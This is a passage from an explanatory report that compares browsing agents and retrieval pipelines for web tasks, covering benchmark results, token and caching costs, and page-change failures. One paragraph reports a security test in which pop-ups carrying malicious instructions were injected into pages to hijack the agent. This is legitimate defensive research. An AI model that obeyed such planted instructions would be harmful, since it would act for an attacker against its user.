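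An agent can also save space by keeping only parts of a page, with their wording unchanged. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) numbers every line of the accessibility tree and uses a small model to select the lines that matter for the task. The software deletes the other lines and notes how many it removed. The main model then uses the shortened tree to choose an action.

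With GPT-4.1 as the main model, having GPT-5-mini choose the lines removed 61% of the tree on WorkArena and 53% on WebArena. The success rate barely changed on WorkArena, from 53.6% to 53.2%, and rose from 36.5% to 39.6% on WebArena. Cutting the tree off after 5,000 tokens instead lowered the success rate to 44.5% on WorkArena and 29.1% on WebArena.

Keyword matching was less reliable. It lowered success on WorkArena to 45.8% when it removed about as much as FocusAgent did, and it matched the full tree's success rate only when it removed much less. Kerboua and colleagues think it deletes lines that share no words with the goal but that the agent needs in order to understand the page. The "Accept cookies" button in the kettle example is one such line.

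The effect of pruning depended on the main model, much as the effect of HTML did. The weaker Qwen3-235B improved from 27.0% to 38.2% on WorkArena. When GPT-4.1-mini chose the lines for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score fell from 56.7% to 52.7%, mostly because those lines held too little information to determine the state of the page.

A security test produced an extreme case of the same problem. The researchers added pop-ups containing malicious instructions, and a version of FocusAgent removed them from the tree so well that the attacks almost never succeeded. But the pop-ups were still open in the browser and blocked the page. Because the agent couldn't see them, it couldn't close them, and it completed only about 2% of its tasks.

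Research agents can select larger pieces. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Sieve, which shows the agent each search result's section headings with a short snippet and lets it request a single section. The agent can also filter its searches by title, section or date. For example, it could ask for heatwave plans published after 2020 with a section that mentions school closures.

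Across three sets of questions on stored pages, Sieve scored 0.7 to 3.1 points higher than the best agent that opened whole pages, and used 21% to 51% fewer tokens. Fetching sections without the filters also saved tokens, but lowered accuracy in six of nine comparisons. Removing the snippets from the results lowered Sieve's score by 2.9 to 6.8 points. Headings alone apparently don't give the agent enough evidence of what a section contains to choose well.

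*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) applies a similar idea to pages that the agent operates. It divides each page into regions, such as a menu, a product list or a form, and a model writes one sentence about each. The agent skims these sentences, chooses the regions that look useful, and extracts details only from those. The software keeps the link between each region and its controls, so the agent can still click and type.

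On 165 WebArena tasks, the agent completed 58.8% with this method and 41.2% when it received the full accessibility tree in one prompt. The full-tree version also had a shorter record of its earlier steps, which may explain part of the drop. The main model was GLM-4-32B, a fairly small open model, so the benefit might be smaller for models that handle long pages well.

The average prompt shrank from 8,793 tokens to 1,850, but the agent used about 30% more tokens in total because it called the model many more times to skim, select and extract.

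## Which design does better on the same tasks?

Which design does better depends on the task. An agent that only searches and reads can do very well at gathering facts from many pages, and it usually needs far fewer tokens than one that browses. On live sites where the answer depends on filters and sorting, most browsing agents have beaten a simple search. For purchases, much depends on whether the site gives the agent a function for placing an order or only the buttons that people use.

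Few studies test both designs on the same tasks with the same model. In the most carefully controlled one, the retrieval-and-summary pipeline did better, but the browsing agent probably had a weaker search engine.

### A test with four simulated shops

For *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2026) set up four simulated online shops with 4,421 product offers from real shops' pages. The tasks involve comparing shops. One task is to find every offer for a computer case that fits a 240 mm radiator and a 330 mm graphics card. Some tasks have as many as 11 correct offers.

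The researchers built four agents, each with a different way of using the shops:

- The browsing agent clicks links and fills in forms. It reads each page's accessibility tree and keeps notes between steps. It gets no screenshots, because they had lowered scores in earlier tests on these shops.
- The index agent uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a model answers from text that a search engine finds for it. The search engine has already crawled every page of the four shops and removed the menus and markup. The agent never visits the shops.
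- The MCP agent calls functions that each shop provides through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Each shop has its own functions and its own format for results.
- The NLWeb agent sends each shop a question in ordinary language, and every shop returns product data in the same format.

An agent completes a search task by returning exactly the right set of offers, and a purchase task by putting the right products in the cart or ordering them. The table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-5, followed by the average tokens and time per task across GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini.

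| | Browsing | Index | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific product (23 tasks) | 74% | 83% | 87% | 87% |
| Vague request (19 tasks) | 60% | 74% | 47% | 53% |
| Cheapest product (26 tasks) | 75% | 72% | 69% | 65% |
| Purchases (15 tasks) | 67% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| All tasks | 69% | 79% | 73% | 73% |
| Tokens per task | 234,800 | 57,700 | 112,000 | 77,700 |
| Time per task | 367 seconds | 83 seconds | 87 seconds | 81 seconds |

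The index agent's task completion rate was ten percentage points higher than the browsing agent's, and it used about a quarter of the tokens and less than a quarter of the time. The browsing agent took 23 steps per task on average, while the index agent typically sent between two and six queries. With GPT-5, finding all the offers for a specific product took the browsing agent more than ten minutes and 314,000 tokens, compared with about two minutes and 101,000 tokens for the index agent.

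The browsing agent completed more tasks than the MCP and NLWeb agents on vague requests and cheapest-product searches, a better showing than in the overall results. It also completed slightly more cheapest-product searches than the index agent, 75% against 72%, a difference of less than one task out of 26. The index agent had the higher F1 score on those searches, 0.78 against 0.75, so its incomplete or partly wrong lists were closer to correct.

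With GPT-5-mini, however, the index agent led the browsing agent by 15 to 26 points on the three kinds of search, including 69% to 54% on searches for the cheapest products. Across all tasks, switching to the smaller model lowered the browsing agent's score by about 20 points and the index agent's by about 14. Operating pages seems to require more capability than querying an index does.

The paper is inconsistent about its headline result. According to the abstract, the other three agents beat the browsing agent by 11 percentage points in task completion, but the body and the F1 table show the 11 points as a difference in F1. The abstract is not far wrong, because completion rates averaged over both models and the four kinds of task give about the same figure. With GPT-5 alone, however, the MCP and NLWeb agents led by only four points. The paper also reports 91 tasks, although the four groups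 add up to 83.

In a longer technical report with the same title, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) also tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Averaged over all four models, the browsing agent had an F1 score of 0.67, and the other designs scored between 0.75 and 0.77. On vague requests, though, the browsing agent scored slightly higher than the index, at 0.63 against 0.61. Much of that lead comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.60 with the browser and only 0.41 with the index.

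### What favoured the index

The search engine had a complete copy of all four shops and nothing else. The shops did not change during the test, so the copy never went out of date. Real shops change their prices and stock, and some block crawlers. Steiner and colleagues acknowledge that an index like theirs needs regular re-crawling.

The index agent could also search all four shops with one query. The browsing agent had to go to each shop, find the search box, type a query and read the results. The MCP and NLWeb agents needed at least four queries to cover the shops once, so the index agent could refine its search more with the same number of queries.

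The designs also used different search engines. The index matched queries to offers by meaning, using *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. According to Steiner and colleagues, the MCP and NLWeb agents searched the same way, but the browsing agent had only each shop's ordinary text search. Some of the gap may therefore come from the quality of the search results. Researchers could measure how much by putting the embedding search behind the shops' own search boxes and running the browsing agent again.

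Even with these advantages, the index agent often missed correct offers. With GPT-4.1 it missed 63, and 59 of those had never appeared in its search results, partly because it usually searched only once or twice per task. With Claude Sonnet 4 it missed 84, but 47 of those had appeared in the results and the model did not select them. A better search engine would help with GPT-4.1's errors but not with most of Claude's.

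The MCP agent had the opposite problem. It returned 199 wrong offers with GPT-4.1 and 131 with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 60 and 36 for the index agent. The report gives no matching count for the browsing agent, so we can't tell whether that agent would have avoided these mistakes.

### Deep search within a live site

Steiner and colleagues' shops were simulated, and most of their search tasks could be answered from stored product pages. Live shopping sites are much larger, and shoppers often rely on filters and sorting to narrow the results. *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 150 shopping requests. The researchers started with 50 simple requests from earlier benchmarks and had GPT-4o invent new ones, then make them harder over several rounds. Each round added a product attribute such as a brand, a filter such as a minimum of 500 reviews, or a sorting preference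 such as lowest price first.

| System | How it finds products | Requests fully met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Google Search | Reads screenshots of the top-ranked page | 7.3% |
| Agent-E | Browses using the DOM | 6.7% |
| SeeAct | Browses using screenshots and HTML elements | 10.7% |
| WebVoyager | Browses using marked screenshots | 16.0% |
| Browser Use | Browses using screenshots and HTML | 32.0% |
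| Gemini Deep Research | Researches in many steps and writes a report | 30.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Researches in many steps and writes a report | 30.0% |

Three of the four browsing agents beat the simple search, and the gap was clearest on harder requests. The simple search met 16% of the easy requests, 6% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, while the browsing agents averaged 28.5%, 17% and about 10%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone can't satisfy filters and sorting preferences, which require an agent to operate the site's controls.

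The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the simple search read only one page per request. A pipeline that opened ten product pages and compared them might have met many of the same requirements. The two deep research products are closer to such a pipeline, although OpenAI describes its product as browsing the web by itself. Overall, they did about as well as the best browsing agent. Even on sorting, they met more than half of the requirements, compared with 31% for Browser Use. OpenAI's product met 20% of the hard requests, twice the average for browsing agents.

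Those results need some caution because people graded the deep research answers, while GPT-4o graded the rest. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 86% of its overall verdicts. Judging by the percentages, the deep research products also seem to have been tested on fewer requests.

Browsing agents also failed to use some page controls. One agent couldn't set a price range because it had no action for dragging the slider. Others overlooked small sorting menus or repeatedly clicked the same unresponsive element. When an overly specific search found nothing, they often didn't try a broader one. The deep research products sometimes claimed that a suitable item existed when none did, or linked to a general page instead of the item.

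Steiner and colleagues cite *DeepShop*, by Lyu and colleagues, as finding a ten-point F1 advantage for retrieval over browsing, but in its main results three of the four browsing agents did better than retrieval. The two studies don't really conflict, because Steiner and colleagues' search engine had every relevant page, while the simple search in *DeepShop* had one page from Google.

Neither study covers the whole of shopping. The benchmark paper *AgenticShop* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks, including these two sets of tasks, limit the agent to finding products or navigating chosen platforms. Real shoppers also explore more widely before they know what they want.

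### Gathering facts from many websites

A person might want to know which gyms within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in New York offer classes before 7 a.m. An agent can find nearby gyms on a map and then check the timetable on each gym's website. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) contains 214 tasks of this kind, many from people who had recently had to do something similar. The answers are spread over more than 525 pages on 258 websites.

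Neither design did well on these tasks in 2024. The table shows the results with GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time. Answers can earn partial credit, for example for a number close to the right one.

| Method | Average score | Tasks answered | Average score when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone, with a worked example | 22.2 | 89.5% | 24.8 |
| Google Search | 11.8 | 60.2% | 19.5 |
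| Google Search, with a worked example | 10.7 | 48.1% | 22.4 |
| SeeAct (browsing) | 4.1 | 15.5% | 26.3 |
| SeePlanAct (browsing) | 11.1 | 35.9% | 30.9 |

The model scored highest without using the web, mainly because it nearly always gave an answer. SeePlanAct, a version of SeeAct with a plan and a memory, scored about the same as the search agents. It answered fewer tasks but was more accurate when it answered.

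Yoran and colleagues looked at why the search agents failed on 33 development tasks. In 80% of the errors, the agents had not retrieved the information they needed. In 38.5% of those retrieval failures, the information was available through a tool on a web page, such as a map that measures distances, so operating a page might have helped with roughly three in ten of all the errors. In half of the retrieval failures, the search returned irrelevant results, which a better search could have fixed.

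*INFOGENT* (Gangi Reddy, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can work in either a search mode or a browser mode. A navigator finds promising pages, an extractor copies out the relevant paragraphs, and an aggregator selects which ones to keep and reports what is still missing to the navigator. In search mode, the navigator calls Google's search API and a scraper downloads the pages. In browser mode, the navigator clicks and types, and the extractor reads screenshots.

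The researchers tested the two modes on different questions and with different models, so the results are a poor comparison of the two designs. They tested search mode with GPT-4o-mini on questions about Wikipedia. On 531 questions from FRAMES, which require combining information from several pages, it scored 53.3%, seven points more than MindSearch, another search system. They tested browser mode with GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, mainly on *AssistantBench*. Browser mode cost $1.52 per task and search mode about two cents, but the difference in models makes that comparison nearly meaningless.

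Browser mode can still be compared with the earlier agents. With GPT-4o, it scored 15.3% on the main *AssistantBench* test, ahead of both search agents and SeePlanAct, which all used GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers also ran browser mode with GPT-4-Turbo on 31 multi-page questions that Wikipedia can answer, which gives a comparison within one model:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SeeAct (browsing) | 7.5% |
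| Google Search | 9.6% |
| Google Search, with a worked example | 27.3% |
| SeePlanAct (browsing) | 30.0% |
| INFOGENT (browsing) | 49.0% |

The browsing agents here include both the worst and the best performers. They share much the same browser controls but differ in how they plan and keep track of what they have found. Adding one worked example to the prompt nearly tripled the search agent's score. On questions like these, such choices seem to matter more than whether the agent clicks or calls a search tool. The extractor and aggregator could work with either mode, so Gangi Reddy and colleagues' lead over the search agents is weak evidence about the browser itself.

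Browsing in their system depended on a strong model. Using GPT-4o-mini as the navigator lowered the score on the development tasks from 19.2% to zero, while using it as the extractor or the aggregator lowered it by only two or three points. Even with GPT-4o, the navigator struggled with Google Maps and could get stuck on a pop-up asking for the user's location, so the map tasks that the search agents failed were hard for this browsing agent too.

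Better models have since raised browsing scores a good deal. On Princeton University's *AssistantBench* leaderboard, the agent program Browser Use scored 38.8% on 33 tasks with OpenAI's o3 and 35.2% with GPT-5. SeePlanAct had scored 12.7% with GPT-4-Turbo on a development set of the same size. The leaderboard includes no search agent, so it doesn't show how the two designs now compare. Its scores are from 2025, and Princeton's *HAL* project, which runs it, has paused adding new models.

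More recent browsing results come from the makers of the software. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 tasks on live websites, including searches, forms and downloads. GPT-5.5 came second, 12 points behind. The company wrote the benchmark, and the tasks are different from those in *AssistantBench*, but an agent that completes most of its tasks is far ahead of the agents of 2024.

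### The leaders on BrowseComp

BrowseComp has become the usual test for gathering information on the web. Steel, a company that provides browsers for agents, keeps a list of the scores developers have reported. The table shows some of the leading systems as of 30 October 2026, with their set-ups where the list describes them.

| System | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2% | Four agents working in parallel |
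| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | One agent |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | Shortens its context at 300,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | One agent with search, fetch, code execution and other tools |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | One agent with search, fetch, code execution and tool calls from code |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | Search, Python and "Browse" |
| AREX-2 (27 billion parameters) | 84.0% | Up to 1,500 turns, with the same model summarising pages |

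A multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5 scored higher than any of these, at 93.3%, according to R&D World (2026). Small models have also improved quickly. In September 2026, AREX-2 scored about 20 points higher than Qwen-UI-Agent, a model of the same size, had scored two months earlier.

The Claude models got their scores using search and fetch tools and code, with no mention of a browser. If the other tools in Claude Opus 5's set-up don't include one, adding a browser could raise its score by at most 9.2 points, because it already answers 90.8% of the questions correctly. Despite its name, BrowseComp seems to test persistence in searching much more than skill in operating pages, so its scores are weak evidence about tasks like filtering a shop's products.

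The list doesn't name the tools behind the OpenAI scores. "Browse" in the Gemini entry could mean operating pages or just opening them, so that entry's score can't be counted as a result for browser control.

Other parts of the set-up also affect the scores. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 could each use up to ten million tokens on a question. The same model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 78.6% when it discarded all its old context at intervals and 69.0% when it used a simpler method of condensing it. Using several agents raised Claude Mythos 5's score by 5.3 points.

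Claude Mythos 5 also leads DRACO, another research benchmark, with 86.4%, according to Steel. The score is reported without a description of the tools, so it isn't evidence for either design.

None of the leading BrowseComp entries gives the same model's score with and without browser control. Wizwand's November 2025 table, *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which can operate a browser, at 68.9% and OpenAI Deep Research at 51.5%. The two products may use different models, so the 17-point gap can't be attributed to the browser. The clearest same-model tests so far come from academic studies such as Steiner and colleagues', which use much smaller sets of websites.

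### Purchases and other transactions

In Steiner and colleagues' purchase tasks, the browsing agent with GPT-5 completed 10 of 15, while each of the others completed 14. The browsing agent also used 182,000 tokens per task, about ten times as many as the index agent, and took more than six minutes, compared with 35 seconds. Steiner and colleagues attribute its failures to trouble navigating and filling in forms.

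The purchase tasks compared filling in web forms with calling functions, rather than browsing with retrieval, so the index had little to do with that result. A stored copy of a product page can't take an order, so the researchers gave the index agent ready-made Python functions for adding products to a cart and checking out. The MCP and NLWeb agents had similar functions from the shops. Only the browsing agent had to find the right buttons and type the address and card details into a form.

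A browsing agent could also handle the forms. In the technical report, Steiner and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, an older model than GPT-5, completed all 15 purchase tasks with the browser, in 79 seconds on average. No other combination of model and interface did as well. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 13 with the browser. GPT-5-mini did poorly with both designs, completing eight tasks by browsing and seven with the index and its functions. With only 15 tasks, a few mistakes change these scores a lot, but GPT-5's weak result seems to reflect a problem with pairing that model with the browser more than a limit of browsing.

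An agent without such functions usually needs to use the web page. On public websites, Cai and colleagues' untrained model completed about three times as many operation goals with a browser as with search tools alone. Good functions can make a browser less important, even on sites built to test browsing. Steiner and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which agents calling WebArena's functions had a 15% higher success rate than agents browsing the same sites.

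Shops would have to build and maintain these functions before agents could use them, and Steiner and colleagues are uncertain how many will. On a shop's site without them, a retrieval-and-summary pipeline may find the right kettle at the right price, but it can't buy it.

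## What do the extra steps cost?

Each extra step requires another call to the model, and the agent sends its instructions and the current page with every call. If it also sends every earlier page, the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A browsing agent therefore usually costs more per task than a retrieval-and-summary pipeline. How much more depends on what the agent keeps from earlier steps, on discounts for repeated text, and on which model processes the pages.

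### A simple cost model

Suppose an agent takes $T$ steps. At every step the model reads a fixed prompt of $c$ tokens, which contains the instructions and the task, and a new page of $o$ tokens. If the agent keeps every page, the model reads one page at the first step, two at the second and $T$ at the last. The total input is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c + t\,o) = Tc + o\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

If the agent keeps only the current page, as BrowserAgent does, the total is $T(c+o)$. Both formulas leave out the agent's notes and past actions, which are usually short.

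For example, an agent that takes 23 steps, with a prompt of 2,000 tokens and pages of 8,000 tokens each, would send about 2.25 million tokens in total if it kept every page and 230,000 if it kept only the current one. The second total is realistic, since Steiner and colleagues' browsing agent also averaged 23 steps and used about 235,000 tokens. Doubling the steps to 46 would double the smaller total but nearly quadruple the larger one, to 8.7 million. With a context window of 128,000 tokens, an agent that kept every page would run out of room at the 16th page.

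Suppose a pipeline answers the same question from five pages of the same size. It searches once and gets 2,000 tokens of results. A summariser then reads each page once and returns a 500-token summary of it. The main model reads 33,500 tokens across seven calls (one to search, five to visit pages and one to answer), and the summariser reads 40,000. The total of 73,500 is about a third of what the leaner browsing agent sends.

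The pipeline uses more tokens per page than the browsing agent (14,700 against 10,000), but fewer in total because it reads five pages while the agent looks at 23. A browsing agent that finished in seven steps would send slightly fewer tokens than the pipeline, and some tasks are that short. *Skim* (Wong, Nath and colleagues, 2026) profiled three browsing agents on 151 tasks on live websites and reports a median of four steps. It also says that 80% of the tasks need at least seven steps, which contradicts that median. "At least" may be an error for "at most".

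### Discounts for repeated text

Most of the 2.25 million tokens are text that the model has already processed. With *prompt caching*, model providers store their processed version of the start of a request. If the next request starts with exactly the same text, they charge a much lower rate for the repeated text.

Let $r_w$ be the price per token of processing and storing new text, and $r_c$ the price of reading it again. The input for an agent that keeps every page then costs

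$$r_w\,(c + To) + r_c\left((T-1)\,c + o\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}\right).$$

The part of the cost that grows with the square of $T$ remains, but at the lower price. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) derives the same pattern for agents that turn textbooks into formal mathematics. It adds that caching raises the part proportional to $T$, because storing text costs extra.

For GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives $2 per million ordinary input tokens, $2.50 to store new text for 30 minutes and $0.10 to read it again. The smaller GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens, according to an earlier list from OpenAI. At these prices, the input in the example costs:

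| Design | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing agent that keeps every page | 2,254,000 | $4.51 | $0.67 |
| Browsing agent that keeps the current page | 230,000 | $0.46 | $0.38 |
| Pipeline with GPT-6.2 Sol as summariser | 73,500 | $0.15 | $0.10 |
| Pipeline with GPT-6 Luna as summariser | 73,500 | $0.07 | $0.02 |

Caching shrinks the gap between the two browsing agents from tenfold to less than twofold. The agent that discards old pages gains little from caching because its fixed prompt is the only text it repeats.

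The table leaves out the cost of output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol's output costs $10 per million tokens, and caching doesn't reduce that. If the main model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each call, this would add $0.23 to the browsing agent's bill and $0.07 to the pipeline's.

In the example, 92% of the tokens sent by the agent that keeps everything are repeats. The share can be higher in real agents. In the coding-agent logs analysed in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), cached text made up 94.75% of all tokens and new, uncached input only 0.017%. A published token total is therefore a poor guide to an agent's bill unless it separates cached tokens from the rest.

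The discount covers only an unbroken stretch from the start of the request, so if an agent deletes an old page, everything after it counts as new text. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) notes that this can make the next request more expensive, even if the shorter history saves money later. In the example, deleting the first of 23 pages would mean processing the other 22 again, for $0.44 instead of about $0.02. To save money by forgetting, an agent should delete many pages at once or never keep them.

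Rereading has also become cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, cached text normally costs 10% of the ordinary input price, but 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 rate followed a 75% price cut in September 2026, which Axios covered in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At Fable 5.1's base price, the cut lowers the cost of the repeated text in the example from $2.07 to $0.52.

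### Cheaper readers and falling prices

A pipeline can give the longest texts to the cheapest model. In the example, reading the five pages costs less than half a cent with GPT-6 Luna and would cost eight cents with GPT-6.2 Sol. But if the cheaper model is weak, the lost accuracy can outweigh the savings. NestBrowse answered 11 fewer questions out of 100 when a small model read its pages. A browsing agent can also use a small model to shorten pages, as FocusAgent does, but the main model still has to choose every action.

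Pipelines can benefit more than browsing agents from discounts for work that isn't urgent. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Sol's prices if the customer can wait up to two hours for a reply, and 40% for up to eight hours. A company that wants summaries of 10,000 pages by morning can easily use these discounts. A browsing agent needs each reply before it can act again, so 23 steps with a two-hour wait for each could take almost two days. Anthropic has a half-price batch service but doesn't offer it for its hosted agent sessions, because they are interactive.

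Model prices are falling quickly. OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Luna's input price from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens in July 2026, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. Claude Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper than Fable 5.1, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A uniform price cut lowers the cost of both designs by the same percentage. Cheaper small models mostly help pipelines, and cheaper rereading mostly helps agents that keep a long history.

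### Are the extra tools the expensive part?

Yu and colleagues argue that pipelines incur "a very high cost due to calling the additional tools", meaning parsers such as Jina and summarisers such as GPT-4o. In the example, a search costs one cent at OpenAI's or Anthropic's rate of $10 per 1,000, and summarising with GPT-6.2 Sol costs eight cents. With caching, these two tools account for about nine of the pipeline's 11 cents, so tools do make up most of its cost. The parser may cost nothing extra, since Anthropic charges only for the tokens its fetch tool returns.

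The leaner browsing agent still costs $0.38, more than three times as much as the pipeline. It would match the pipeline's cost only if it finished in about seven steps, or about two if the pipeline used GPT-6 Luna to summarise. So the claim holds for short browsing tasks and expensive summarisers, but not in general. Search fees can also add up in long research runs, at a dollar per hundred searches. A browsing agent can avoid them by typing its queries into a search engine's page.

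A tool poorly suited to the task can cost far more. Chen and colleagues compared Anthropic's basic fetch tool with a newer version that lets the model filter pages with code, using the same pages, model and question. On 8-kilobyte test pages, the filtering version, which is meant to save tokens, used roughly 8 to 22 times as many input tokens as the basic one, and both found the answer. One call on a 128-kilobyte page used about two million tokens and cost around $4.

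The filter had little to discard in this test because the question needed codes from across the whole page. The pages were also short, about 2,000 tokens by Anthropic's rule of thumb of four characters per token, so even perfect filtering could have saved very little. The extra tokens may come from the model rereading its context after each piece of code, but Chen and colleagues couldn't observe the service's internal workings. They didn't test long, mostly irrelevant pages, where filtering is most likely to save more tokens than it adds.

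Basic fetching also uses tokens in ways that are easy to miss. On a 2-kilobyte page, a failed fetch used about as many input tokens as a successful one at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On a 4-kilobyte page, OpenAI's service used about nine times as many tokens as the page itself contained, mostly for search and tool text. The input to Anthropic's basic tool grew with the page, reaching about 760,000 tokens for a 2-megabyte page, unless the developer set a limit.

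### Browser machines and waiting time

Anthropic's browser toolset adds about 6,600 tokens of tool definitions to every request a browsing agent makes, more than three times the length of the example's entire fixed prompt. Over 23 steps, that comes to about 150,000 tokens, or $0.30 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's input price of $2 per million. Caching reduces this to a few cents because the definitions never change.

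The browser also needs a machine to run on. Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026), in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, put one browser's memory use at about 500 megabytes and estimate the cost of a browsing task as follows:

| Part of the bill | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|
| Running the browser | $0.02 to $0.05 |
| Model tokens | $0.04 to $0.35 |
| Retries after failures | $0.04 to $0.13 |
| Total | $0.10 to $0.53 |

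Tham works for Unbrowse, which sells a way to avoid browsers, and the paper calls the figures illustrative. The figures assume Claude Opus 4's prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices of $4 and $20, the estimated token cost for the same amount of text would fall to between one and nine cents. The browser, a minor expense at the old prices, could then cost as much as the model.

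Cheaper tokens don't reduce the time a task takes. For Wong and colleagues' agents, the median step took 4.7 seconds of model time and 6.6 seconds of browser time. The agent usually has to see the result of one click before it can choose the next, so 23 steps at that pace take more than four minutes. A pipeline can fetch and summarise its five pages at the same time, which in the example would cut the main model's calls from seven to three and its input from 33,500 tokens to 12,500.

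Tham and colleagues measured the delay from the browser alone, with no language model involved. On 94 live domains, a scripted browser averaged 3.4 seconds, while direct calls to the data services that the sites' own pages use averaged 0.95 seconds. This was the best case for direct calls, because the software had already learned which service to call. Learning that took a median of 8.2 seconds on unfamiliar sites.

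Much of the time and money spent on browsing goes on getting to the right page. In the median task that Wong and colleagues studied, two-thirds of the steps only moved the agent from one page to another. A plain download contained everything needed for the answer in 55.8% of tasks. For nine tasks, the researchers wrote programs that went straight to the right address, downloaded the page and had a small model extract the answer. These programs cost 18 to 101 times less than the browsing agents, with no loss of accuracy.

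But the programmers already knew how each site builds its addresses. When the researchers simply put plain downloads and the small model into an ordinary agent's loop, average task success dropped by 60%. An agent takes the expensive steps partly to find its way around an unfamiliar site.

### Cost per task in 2026

Few of the cost figures published in 2026 are for browsing agents on live websites. The closest match is from Wong and colleagues, whose agents used GPT-4o, by then an old model. Hwang and colleagues estimated the cost of their agent, WebChallenger, across four benchmarks, one of which uses live sites. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as comparing products and planning trips, but tested command-line agents such as Codex and Claude Code rather than purpose-built browsing agents. *WebPageBench* (2026) and *WebArena-Pro*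 (2026) use websites that the researchers host themselves.

| Source | Agent and model | Websites | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Three browsing agents, GPT-4o | Live | $0.20 to $0.50 |
| Hwang and colleagues | WebChallenger, small open models | Live and self-hosted | About $0.03 |
| Huang and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | Live | $0.10 |
| Huang and colleagues | Codex, GPT-6 Sol | Live | About $0.87 |
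| *WebPageBench* | OpenManus, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Self-hosted | $0.12 |
| *WebArena-Pro* | Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | Self-hosted | $0.55 |
| *WebArena-Pro* | Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | Self-hosted | $1.29 |
| *WebArena-Pro* | GenericAgent, Claude Opus 4.7 | Self-hosted | About $2.67 |

The highest figure is almost 90 times the lowest, but both the tasks and the agents differ. WebChallenger used 270,000 tokens per task, more than the leaner browsing agent in the example, but cost only three cents because its models are cheap. The WebPageBench run averaged only 7.8 steps but took 221 seconds per task.

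Wong and colleagues write that browsing costs 10 to 100 times as much as retrieval, but cite no measurement for retrieval. None of these studies ran a browsing agent and a pipeline with the same model on the same live tasks. The best matched comparison is still the one Steiner and colleagues ran in simulated shops, where the index agent used about a quarter of the browsing agent's tokens.

A low cost per attempt matters less if most attempts fail. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of tasks and Codex with GPT-6 Sol passed 39%. Dividing cost per attempt by pass rate gives about $0.31 per passed task for Luna and $2.24 for Sol. Sol is worth the extra money only if a failure would lose the user a lot of time or money.

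The program that runs the model also affects the cost. GPT-6 Sol cost almost twice as much per task in Qwen Code as in Codex, and it passed fewer tasks. Extra reasoning raised the cost too, but it did not always raise the pass rate. Raising GPT-6 Sol's reasoning effort in Codex from the lowest to the highest setting multiplied the cost by five and raised the pass rate from 30% to 45%. The step from "high" to "xhigh" added 22% to the cost, and the pass rate fell slightly.

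### Training in a browser

The number of attempts a browser can complete limits how an agent can learn. Playwright is hard to run in parallel, so earlier set-ups managed only one or two attempts a minute. Yu and colleagues got more than 50 a minute from one 32-core server.

BrowserAgent learned from 5,300 recorded runs. A server would need between two and four days to record them at the old speed of one or two a minute, but less than two hours at the new speed of 50 a minute. The difference matters more for reinforcement learning, in which the agent makes new attempts throughout training. Search-R1 trained for 500 rounds of 512 attempts, or 256,000 in total. With a browser, that many attempts would take three to six months at the old speed and three and a half days at the new one.

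These times hold only if every attempt runs as fast as those on Yu and colleagues' server, where the browsers displayed an offline copy of Wikipedia. Tham and colleagues estimate that 64 browsers would also need about 32 gigabytes of memory. A tool that searches stored passages needs no browser, which helps explain why developers could train search agents at this scale first.

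## What goes wrong when a page changes while the agent is using it?

A live page keeps running while the model decides what to do, so the page may change before the model clicks. The click may land on an advert that has just loaded, or confirm a purchase at a price that has just risen. Other steps fail because the click misses, the site returns an error or a script loads late. Each of these problems may be uncommon, but a long task has many steps where one can occur.

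### The gap between checking and acting

According to *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model spends 5 to 15 seconds per step reasoning between reading a page and acting on it. Programmers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use", a term familiar from operating systems, where a program can check that a file is safe and then open a different file that someone has swapped in.

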